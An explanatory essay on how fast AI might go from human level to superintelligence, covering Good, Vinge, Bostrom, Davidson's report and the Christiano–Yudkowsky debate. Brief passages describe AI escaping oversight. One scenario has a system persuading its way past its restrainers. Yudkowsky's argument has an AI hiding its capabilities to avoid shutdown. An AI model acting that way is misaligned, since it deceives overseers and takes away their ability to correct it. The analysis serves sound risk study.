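# Gradual Improvement or Sudden Singularity: How the Path to Superintelligence Affects Warning and Response

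## What "singularity" and "takeoff" mean, and why smooth is not the same as slow

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff, and writers on the subject have disagreed for decades about what it would look like. Some expect one sudden step, while others expect a climb that people could follow from each model to the next. Those who expect a climb disagree about whether it would last decades or months. The path would affect how much warning governments, companies and the public get, and how long they have to act on it.

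As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have solved some famous open problems in mathematics. At the leading AI companies, they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. They still fall short of good professionals at a lot of ordinary work, so whether a takeoff has begun depends a good deal on how one defines its start.

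### From Good to Vinge

The statistician I. J. Good described the central idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined a machine good enough that people could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, and people would hand every problem of science and technology over to machines. Whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on the machines, so Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

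The most widely quoted version came six years later, in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, as today's leading AI systems do. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

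If a machine beats people at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one of these, then it could design a better machine, as Good argued. But his premises don't determine the pace. Machines could keep designing better machines even if each generation took ten years to design or each improvement were half the size of the last, though hardly anyone would call that an explosion. Good also started with a machine that was already better than everyone at everything. He left out the earlier years, when lesser machines might do a tenth or a half of the design work, and much of the later disagreement is about those years.

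Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, traced the word "singularity" to a 1950s conversation in which the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann discussed technology accelerating towards some "essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, used the word to mean the creation of minds greater than human. He saw four routes to it: computers reaching that level themselves, networks reaching it together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He expected the event within thirty years and wrote that a date before 2005 or after 2030 would surprise him, a window that is still open.

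Vinge expected people to see the singularity approaching, though they tend to remember him for predicting a sudden break. He thought automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, ideas would spread faster, and the notion of a singularity would become commonplace before it happened. If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work behind it. He thought the decisive event itself would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and that for the month or two afterwards (or the day or two) people could reason only by analogy with the rise of humankind. On his account, people could see the general trend for decades and still have almost no warning of the exact date.

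### Three senses of "singularity"

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered at least three ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, separated them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the research group that supported his work. For each idea, he distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one.

Accelerating change is the sense of "singularity" people associate with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Advances in technology speed up further advances, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form of this idea holds that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which a careful forecaster can use to predict when a given machine will arrive.

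Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which the future is hard to predict. On this view, human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and once something smarter produces it instead, the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. In the strong form of the view, nobody can predict that future at all. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess at its level, and to predict any decision of a mind smarter than ours, we would have to be as smart as it is.

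In I. J. Good's sense, the singularity is an intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of the idea, this works like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress surges until it reaches physical limits.

The three core claims are compatible, but the strong claims are not. Someone who extends Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099 is predicting something that is unpredictable according to the strong horizon claim. They are also assuming that progress keeps its old pace after faster minds have taken over the research, which contradicts the strong explosion claim.

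The horizon sense of "singularity" implies little about the shape of the path, because it concerns what observers can know about what lies beyond the horizon. A path could be smooth on every chart and still lead somewhere nobody can picture. The strong form of accelerating change does commit its holders to a smooth path. An intelligence explosion may or may not be smooth, and Yudkowsky noted that the surge need not follow a smooth exponential. In loose current usage, a singularity is any point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast or too strange to predict, two ideas that come from different theories.

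Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by what AI has to improve. In a software explosion, better algorithms and training methods are enough to keep progress accelerating. In an AI-technology explosion, AI must also improve chip design, and in a full-stack explosion it must improve chip manufacturing too. A software gain takes effect once a company has trained its next model, while a gain in chip production may have to wait for a new factory. So two people who both expect an intelligence explosion can disagree widely about its speed if one thinks better software is enough and the other thinks the explosion also requires new factories.

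### Smoothness and speed

A path is smooth, on a given measure, if each step lands close to the earlier trend. A jump, or discontinuity, is a step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose that scores on some test had been rising by ten points a year, and then a new system scored fifty points higher than the previous one, which had come out only a few months earlier. That would be a jump of about five years. Speed depends on how much calendar time the takeoff lasts, so a smooth takeoff can still be fast if the trend is steep.

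All four combinations are possible. The usual model for a smooth, slow path is the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to go the same way, with many people inventing many things over decades and no single moment at which it "happened". A chart of British output across the industrial period shows exponential growth with no visible break. Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent, supplied the standard example of a fast path with a jump, in which researchers get something human-like to work and it far surpasses them within hours to a few years.

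The mixed cases get less attention. A path can include a sudden jump and still be slow overall. Suppose someone finds a missing trick that takes AI overnight from well below human level to human level, but superintelligence takes another thirty years because it depends on new chip factories and slow experiments. Powered flight followed a roughly similar path. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew after earlier ones had failed, but decades passed before many people travelled by air.

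Progress can be both smooth and fast, which the word "gradual" tends to hide. Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote a draft report on takeoff in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined this possibility using effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upwards when algorithms improve. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grew fivefold every year, closing that gap would take nearly six years. If it grew a hundredfold every year, it would take two. Davidson also took seriously a much smaller gap, perhaps tenfold, which would take six months to close at a hundredfold a year. None of these cases involves a jump. Assuming no jump, he put the probability of going from a fifth of tasks to all of them in less than a year at about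 15 percent, and in less than five years at about 60 percent.

People can more easily foresee superintelligence by extrapolating from past progress if that progress is smooth, but its speed determines how long they have to respond once they see it coming. A government that hears "gradual" and concludes that it has decades is confusing smoothness with slowness.

The vocabulary makes this mistake easy. From about 2018, many writers used "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, complained that newcomers, including policy makers, would think the term meant they had more time, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Raemon also argued that superintelligence may well arrive earlier on a smooth path, because AI of middling ability already helps to build its successors, whereas on a sharp path AI does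 little for AI research until near the end. The date of arrival is separate from how long the takeoff lasts, so if the research is equally difficult on both paths, a smooth takeoff could start earlier, last longer and still reach superintelligence sooner.

Whether progress is smooth also depends on the stated measure. The Astral Codex Ten essay gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year while people observe it only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about an improvement on some benchmark, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed, even though the growth rate is the same. Part of Yudkowsky's complaint about gradualists is that nearly everything looks continuous once historians know which quantity to plot, but nobody is told the right one in advance. He is surely right that smoothness on a chart drawn afterwards warns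 nobody. A useful chart may still exist beforehand, though, and whether the ones now in use are any good is an empirical question.

### Timing it by the calendar

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard way to time a takeoff. It starts when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country in 2014. It ends at "strong" superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present humanity. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff improbable.

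Bostrom called the point after which the system's own work is the main source of its further improvement the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on his book, illustrates how far an ordinary company is from it. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching. The gain saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. If Google also drove its employees' cars, fed them and organised their thoughts, a 10 percent gain in all of these services might make them nearly 10 percent more productive. Because this kind of feedback comes in degrees, a crossover need not feel sudden.

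The guide presents Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff as a chain of premises. The premise it identifies as most open to dispute is that heavy investment around human level would either produce explosive growth by itself or bring the crossover close. People often put money and talent into promising projects, and those projects don't usually come to supply most of their own inputs. This is a fair objection to Bostrom's probabilities, but it doesn't affect his definitions.

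Bostrom's definition of a moderate takeoff, one that lasts "months or years," is awkwardly broad. It covers everything from a few months to most of a decade, and a large share of serious forecasts now falls inside it. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive eight months after human-level AI and a forecast that it will take eight years both count as moderate.

### Timing it by tasks

Davidson's 2023 report defines the length of takeoff more precisely, as the time between AI being able to readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and being able to readily do 100 percent, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2022. This definition measures what AI is capable of, whether or not anyone is using it for those tasks.

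He then gave his probabilities for two versions of the clock, one for tasks across the whole economy and one for only those in AI research and development. Both sets of probabilities assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100.

| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | Under 3 months | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the whole economy | about 10% | about 25% | about 50% | about 80% |
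| Tasks in AI research and development | not given | about 10% | about 30% | about 70% |

Davidson's estimated chance of a takeoff in under a year drops from 25 percent to 10 percent if the takeoff is measured from when AI can do a fifth of AI research, rather than a fifth of the economy's tasks. Both figures come from the same view of the future, in which AI takes over AI research earlier than the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research, and progress would already be faster. Measuring from the research threshold makes the takeoff longer because it includes the slower early period.

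These numbers are dated, and Davidson himself called them unstable. He wrote them when he thought AI could not readily do even 1 percent of the economy's tasks, and his middle estimate for training fully capable AI was 10^36 computing operations with the algorithms of 2020. He noted that if the requirement were about 10^31 instead, the chance of a takeoff in under a year on the economy clock would rise from 25 to 40 percent, and the chance of one in under three years from 50 to 70 percent. So in his model, the nearer powerful AI is, the more likely a short takeoff becomes.

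Davidson and Bostrom measure different periods, so Davidson's middle estimate of about three years should not be classed as "moderate" in Bostrom's categories. Davidson's period ends when AI can do every cognitive task about as well as a human professional, which is close to where Bostrom's begins. Davidson's best guess for the next period, from that point to superintelligence, was less than a year. Someone using the same forecast could therefore honestly say that takeoff will last "three years", "under a year" or "about four years", depending on whether they count the first period, the second or both.

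### Timing it by the economy

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based only on world output, not on what machines can do. Takeoff is slow if there is a "complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if output doubles within a year and no four-year doubling has come first. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, mainly because he thinks somewhat worse versions of any important technology tend to appear before the good one.

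World output now doubles about every 25 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19 percent a year, so even the "slow" takeoff includes several years of growth far beyond anything in the modern record.

"Slow" here has little to do with calendar time. In an invented example, annual growth starts at 3 percent and the rate doubles every year, reaching 96 percent in the sixth year.

| Year | Growth during the year | Output at the end (start = 100) |
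|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 109 |
| 3 | 12% | 122 |
| 4 | 24% | 152 |
| 5 | 48% | 224 |
| 6 | 96% | 440 |
| 7 | 192% | 1,284 |

Output more than doubles in the four years from the end of year 1 to the end of year 5, rising from 103 to 224. It first doubles within a single calendar year in year 7. Because the four-year doubling comes first, the path counts as "slow", even though within seven years the world goes from ordinary growth to output nearly tripling in a single year.

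Christiano added that we should likewise see an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and the same path fails this test. Output first doubles over two calendar years in years 5 and 6. If growth had been steady at 3 percent before year 1, output rose by only about 70 percent over the eight years to the end of year 4. A path can be slow with one pair of numbers and fast with another, so the classification depends too much on the choice of four years and one year.

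In a simple model that Christiano has used, total output is the sum of human and AI output, the two are interchangeable, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 percent of human output to 300 percent, which raises the total from two units to four. In the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to one unit, raising the total from about one unit to two. A four-year doubling was therefore just complete before the one-year doubling began, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead multiplies by five every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only a third of human output. No four-year doubling has come before it, so the takeoff counts as fast. Both paths are smooth, since AI output grows by a constant factor every year, and the test separates them by how steep they are. Christiano originally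 gave a fast takeoff, in this sense, about a 30 percent chance. He later said 40 to 50 percent, with most of that probability in scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied a general form of Christiano's test to estimates of world output reaching back to prehistory. It looked for any period in which output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many, and found two apparent cases. Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in a thousand years, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, it doubled in six thousand years with no sign of an earlier doubling within twenty-four thousand. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. A fast takeoff by Christiano's test would therefore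 be the first acceleration of its kind in about five thousand years. That is some evidence against one, but there are two apparent precedents, and the ancient figures are sparse and seem to rest largely on guesses about population.

### When output lags behind ability

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author on the AI Impacts check, came to think that world output was the wrong thing to watch. He argued that AI's abilities would cause faster growth only after a delay, while firms reorganised, built factories and got past the competitors and rules in their way. AI's abilities would also cause the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and that would come after a delay too. Treating growth as the signal assumes that the same abilities would produce both and that the two delays would match, but there is no obvious reason to expect either.

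Kokotajlo gave several ways in which the danger could come before the economic effects. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace clerks, but a political faction might find it worth the money. Rival powers might keep their best systems to themselves and sell nothing. Political and military changes can also be quicker than economic ones. Kokotajlo pointed to the European empires, which by 1700 controlled the oceans and most of the Americas, while world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo was right not to put much weight on the analogy, since one can find historical parallels for almost anything in this debate.

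A takeoff could therefore be smooth in the laboratory and abrupt in the economy. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI improves steadily for years, the applications are profitable and everybody is alarmed, but products spread so slowly that world growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 with no period near 30 percent in between. Under Christiano's test this would count as fast, although people had plenty of notice. In another scenario, a government requisitions the country's big computing centres and produces a human-level system that costs 10,000 dollars per hour of thought. The system soon persuades its way past those who would restrain it, and the point of no return passes. Because the system is so expensive, the economy takes years to accelerate. Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so this disaster would count as slow under the same test.

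*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells an exchange in which Yudkowsky added regulation and deceit as reasons output may not reflect an AI's abilities. Self-driving cars may work for years before governments allow them on the roads, and until then the gain in ability doesn't show up in output. A system that expected people to switch it off if they knew how capable it was would also have reason to appear weaker. Growth would look disappointing until the system no longer needed to hide its abilities.

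Christiano's side answers that it is easy to imagine AI well short of superintelligence being worth trillions of dollars a year, and that companies will pursue that revenue. How reassuring this is depends on the delay between AI being able to do a task and being widely used for it, which Davidson's report roughly estimated. He expected AI's abilities to go from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but actual use to take about ten years to spread from 20 percent of the economy's tasks to more than 95 percent, provided that the AI did what people wanted. He also gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it was adding three trillion dollars a year to the world economy outside AI research, so waiting for growth statistics before responding would carry about that much risk of responding too late.

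Kokotajlo's proposed definition is harder to accept than his objection. He wanted to call a takeoff slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, smaller failures teach people something, the important AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, many projects are near the front, and the world has already turned strange. He was right that these are the things worth caring about, and he admitted that the definition was imprecise. But it makes "slow takeoffs give warning" true by definition. Whether a smooth or long path would produce alarming failures and a worried public is an open factual question, and to ask it, we have to describe the path without mentioning the warning.

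## The arguments for a sudden jump

People who expect a jump on the way to superintelligence mostly rely on four arguments. The first is that self-improvement has a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction. The second is that human evolution seems to have gone through a similar jump. The third is that a system may be only one missing idea away from working. The fourth is that a new method might arrive when the world already has far more computing power and data than the method needs, and improve enormously within days. The arguments are largely independent, so someone who rejects three of them can still expect a jump because of the fourth.

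Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Their posts are collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead of all others quickly, while Hanson expected gradual but very fast growth. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, describes Hanson as expecting no jump or intelligence explosion, but an economy that doubles every few weeks or months once human-level AI has matured. He also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that this prediction has held up poorly, because machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading.

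Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side with an essay on takeoff speeds in 2018. Three years later Yudkowsky replied to it section by section, and the two then argued in a chat room. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains both the reply and the conversation. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about less than Yudkowsky and Hanson did, because Christiano also expects an intelligence explosion and denies only that it will begin with a jump.

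### Criticality

Yudkowsky likes to compare self-improvement to a nuclear pile, the early kind of reactor that physicists made by stacking uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it throws out neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If a pile starts with 1,000 splits and its factor is 0.999, the reaction has died out after 10,000 rounds. If the factor is 1.001, the pile has reached about 22 million splits per round by then. The two piles are almost identical. Applied to AI, the argument goes:

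1. Each improvement that an AI makes to itself leads to further improvements, at an average rate that works like a multiplication factor.
2. Below a factor of 1, self-improvement peters out. Above 1, it compounds.
3. AI will go from below 1 to above 1 in one small step, with little happening beforehand.
4. Once the factor is above 1, the compounding takes very little calendar time.

Premise 1 stretches the comparison. Neutrons escape from a pile, but ideas in AI research aren't lost once somebody has found them. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines that Elon Musk becomes immortal, replaces his brain with an equally capable computer and spends his time tinkering with its algorithms. Suppose he needs a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point. The next change may take longer, because he has used up the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. He finds it eventually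 either way, so the remaining threshold is between improvement that slows down and improvement that speeds up. That difference is much less dramatic than the one between an inert pile and an explosion.

There is some evidence for the petering out in premise 2. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursion Magic* describes Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could improve its own problem-solving rules but slowed to a halt. Yudkowsky argued at the time that a self-improving system should either level off or improve explosively, because only an exactly tuned law of diminishing returns would allow anything in between. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in a published conversation with Yudkowsky that this early work leaned too heavily on a single powerful abstraction. The objection seems fair, because one failed program shows that self-improvement can stop but not that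 a course between the two extremes would require such exact tuning.

Christiano denies premise 3. He says there will be AI that is mediocre at self-improvement before there is AI that is great at it. He also thinks the feedback loop that matters includes people and is already running, since people already improve AI with some help from AI. At some point that help doubles the speed of the whole field, perhaps six months later it doubles it again, and the next doubling takes three months. An AI working alone would overtake this joint effort when it could improve AI roughly as fast. Christiano asked why it should overtake people only when it can double its ability in ten seconds, and not when doubling takes a year.

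Yudkowsky replied that simple feedback loops do not work like this, as the gap between 0.999 and 1.001 shows. He also thought that "before" might mean a month or an hour before. Humans took 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time for evolution. He also doubted that anyone could measure how fast AI research goes. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls.

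Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange. A nuclear pile just below criticality does almost nothing, but the joint effort of people and machines has never been in that state. Partial help is also clearly possible. In many laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor to solve some of the problems. AI systems now write code for their own developers, which is the sort of middling contribution that Christiano predicted. He did think a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds.

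Premise 4 needs more support than the nuclear comparison gives it. At a factor of 1.001, the number of splits takes about 700 rounds to double. Each round in a nuclear pile lasts a fraction of a second, but if a round of AI self-improvement took a month, the doubling would take 58 years. An explosion requires the factor to climb well above 1 or the rounds to be very short. Yudkowsky argues that rounds could be short because minds running a million times as fast as ours would live through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours, and would probably not need the usual year and a half to design the next generation of chips. However, they would still have to wait for factories and experiments, which faster thinking does not by itself speed up.

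### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their genetic material, and only a few million years have passed since their lines separated. One of the two species has been to the Moon. People who expect a jump in AI draw the following argument from this:

1. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by a modest amount.
2. Humans have enormously more power over the world than chimpanzees do.
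3. So among the possible designs for a mind, there are places where a modest change brings an enormous gain in general ability.
4. AI developers will make such a change in one step, before they have built anything halfway.

The difference in premise 1 can look modest or large, depending on what one counts. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, yet chimpanzees are only somewhat cleverer than rhesus monkeys. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-2, so by this standard AI developers take large steps all the time. But in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky attributed the human advantage to "a whole bag of design improvements" that led to one another, which is more than one change even if few genes are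 involved. For example, getting better at guessing what others were thinking made our ancestors better at understanding themselves.

The change was also sudden only on evolution's timescale. It took about seven million years and had intermediate stages. *Homo erectus* probably had language but no mathematics, and spread across most of the Old World without dominating it as we do. But this gives gradualists only limited support. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the history of AI since its founding conference in 1956, then seven million years correspond to about one year. The Astral Codex Ten essay rightly calls the comparison forced, but most people who worry about a sudden jump would still worry about one that took a year.

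The step to premise 3 assumes that humans became powerful because individual brains became more capable. That surely explains some of our power, but by Yudkowsky's own account, humans also added writing, science and other mental tools that required no new brain. Much of the gap in power between us and chimpanzees therefore opened long after our brains had taken their present form.

Christiano's main objection is to premise 4. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for designing technology or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made them far better at both could go unmade for millions of years. Traits that nothing has been optimising often change quickly once something starts to optimise them. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares this to a company that has spent years designing brilliant products but has no sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from nearly nothing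 to millions overnight. AI companies, by contrast, care a great deal about making their systems useful, so they have probably made the easy changes already.

Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they are not general. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, he argued, but the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. Evolution reached a design that generalises this widely by adding rather few genes, without first producing creatures with 95 percent of our generality and a tenth of our impact. He agreed that the curve should look at least somewhat different when engineers aim for generality directly.

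*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* is a post that tries to split Christiano's reply into testable parts. In the discussion of the post, one commenter observes that such changes very likely existed, since otherwise humans could hardly have evolved. The remaining question is whether AI developers will keep finding simple changes of this kind as soon as they become available. Evolution tells us little about that, because it involved no deliberate search for improvements.

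### The missing ingredient

Some machines do nothing until the last part goes in. Yudkowsky's examples include the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which was the first to fly at all and not just a better version of one that flew badly. The argument for AI is short:

1. Some technologies do nothing useful until their last essential part is in place.
2. General intelligence is one of them.
3. By the time somebody finds the last part, the others will be so advanced that the complete system far outperforms everything before it.

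*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates two ways in which a last step might be large. The step might supply a "missing gear", a part that the rest of the system needs in order to work. A copy of a human brain is a likely example, since a copy that is 99 percent finished presumably has far less than 99 percent of the brain's abilities. Or there may be few steps left, so that each covers a large part of the remaining distance. The post counts roughly three major paradigms in the history of AI so far and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. The last one should add only a little if AI needs a similar number again, but it may add a lot if AI needs no more than two new paradigms and nine breakthroughs. The AI researcher Stuart Russell named four breakthroughs that he thought were still missing, among them a better grasp of language and common sense.

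The "few" category of remaining breakthroughs includes zero, which would mean that present methods are enough with minor improvements and somewhat more computing power. In that case there is no last breakthrough to make, and a jump would need some other cause.

Everyone agrees that the technologies described in premise 1 exist, but they disagree about how common they are. Christiano thinks that key insights have mattered relatively little in past applications of AI. Yudkowsky countered with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which added little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in playing strength. He also cited DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, whose predictions of protein shapes shocked specialists who had already been shocked by the first AlphaFold.

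Christiano's reply mainly addresses premise 2. He said that individual AI projects frequently go from broken to working, often because somebody explains a trick that others already know. He does not expect this at the frontier, where researchers have already found the easy improvements. Go had been a neglected field in which individual programmers set the standard. When a large laboratory with a large budget started working on it, performance rose quickly, though in his view by only a few years' worth of progress. If such jumps can happen only in neglected fields, one is unlikely in general intelligence, because so many people are now working on it.

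Premise 3 can fail even if general intelligence has an essential last part. Christiano expects designers to add anything so useful as early as they can, even if it means sacrificing some speed or money, so the first general systems should be weak. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true", but he did not think it would give people much more time, because he expected somebody to give the weak system a hundred times as much computing power.

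### Overhang

Writers on AI call it a hardware overhang when far more computing power is available than the first human-level AI needs to run. There can be an overhang of data too. The argument runs:

1. When a new method first works, much more computing power and data will be available than its inventors have used.
2. The method will become much more capable when they use more.
3. They can do this in days or weeks.

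Yudkowsky's version of the argument starts with a working artificial brain of roughly human design. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, but developers can use a hundred times as many graphics chips to make the artificial one a hundred times as large, and can run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. It may then put more thought into its own design than its builders did. Unlike early humans, a new AI could also start with something close to a superhuman grasp of every subject for which a large set of examples exists. It might play superhuman Go after a day of practice against itself.

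Investment weakens premise 1, because developers who already spend all they can on computing have no great stock of unused chips. But an overhang can exist even when every chip is busy, provided the chips could be doing more valuable work. A company that discovered a much better method could switch all its hardware to it, including the computing centres built for today's models.

Premise 2 depends on the method. A hundred copies of a researcher get more done than one, but they are not obviously cleverer. To get a cleverer system, the company may have to train a larger one, which would cast doubt on premise 3, because training takes time even when the chips are available. An overhang of copies therefore seems more plausible than an overhang of intelligence. It could still be very disruptive, because a company would go from having no human-level workers to having an enormous number as soon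 as it had the first.

### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano's main reply applies to all four arguments. For most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build. If many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build it first. AI that is merely very powerful will therefore come before incredibly powerful AI. It will already have brought almost as much growth and military strength as incredibly powerful AI would, so incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world where strange things are already happening.

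Christiano's argument depends on the profit motive. If somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he says, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half as much for an AI that could only transform the world, and to make "absurd profits" for those six months. Governments have a similar motive, because a state that spent less money earlier could have gained a large military advantage and used it to take the latecomer's property. He applies the same reasoning to runaway self-improvement. If one system could go from ordinary to superintelligent in a day, there would have been a system years earlier that could do it in a month, and the runaway would have started then.

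Yudkowsky accepts that the precursors will exist but denies that they will have nearly the same effects. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago went critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80 percent slower. He asks where to find the company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value, or the cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin and did a tenth of the business. By the same argument, an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might not have 95 percent of the ability of an AI with all 20.

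Yudkowsky also doubts that many people will be trying the right thing. He thinks that important technologies usually begin as what the investor Peter Thiel calls "secrets", truths that people could discover but that are not yet widely known. Many companies were spending billions on better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other medium-sized team with that much computing power was building anything like it. In the same way, one group might spend a billion dollars on the path that leads to superintelligence before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it, even while the AI industry as a whole has plenty of money.

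In 2021 Christiano estimated that roughly $10 billion a year was spent on AI research, and he expected that to reach trillions. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending ever jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Far more people work on AI now, which strengthens the premise that many are trying, though they could still all be taking the wrong approach.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano predicted steady growth in the value of Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, while Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap would greatly surprise him. Yudkowsky expects many things to look normal until shortly before the end, so he predicts little about the meantime, and Christiano complained that he should not then claim credit afterwards. Months later they found a bet, on whether AI would win the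 International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores that year, which counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour. But the bet was a weak test of whether progress jumps, because a steep, smooth trend could have produced the same result.

Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and only shows that each counterexample might not apply. He said one could write a similar essay with sudden progress as the default. He was right that the choice of default needs an argument, and one way to make that argument is to count how often technologies have improved suddenly.

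### What 38 trends show

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) is the most thorough attempt at such a count. The researchers collected possible jumps from their own knowledge, from searches and from members of the public, whom they offered a bounty. They then looked for measures with usable historical data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to deaths from syphilis.

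The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years early. They called a jump large if it was worth at least a century, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that no reasonable continuation of it would have reached the new point.

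Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one. The best known is the nuclear bomb. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives had risen from about 0.5 to 2 times that of the same weight of TNT. In 1945 it rose to about 4,500 times, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the bomb was not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, so there may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness.

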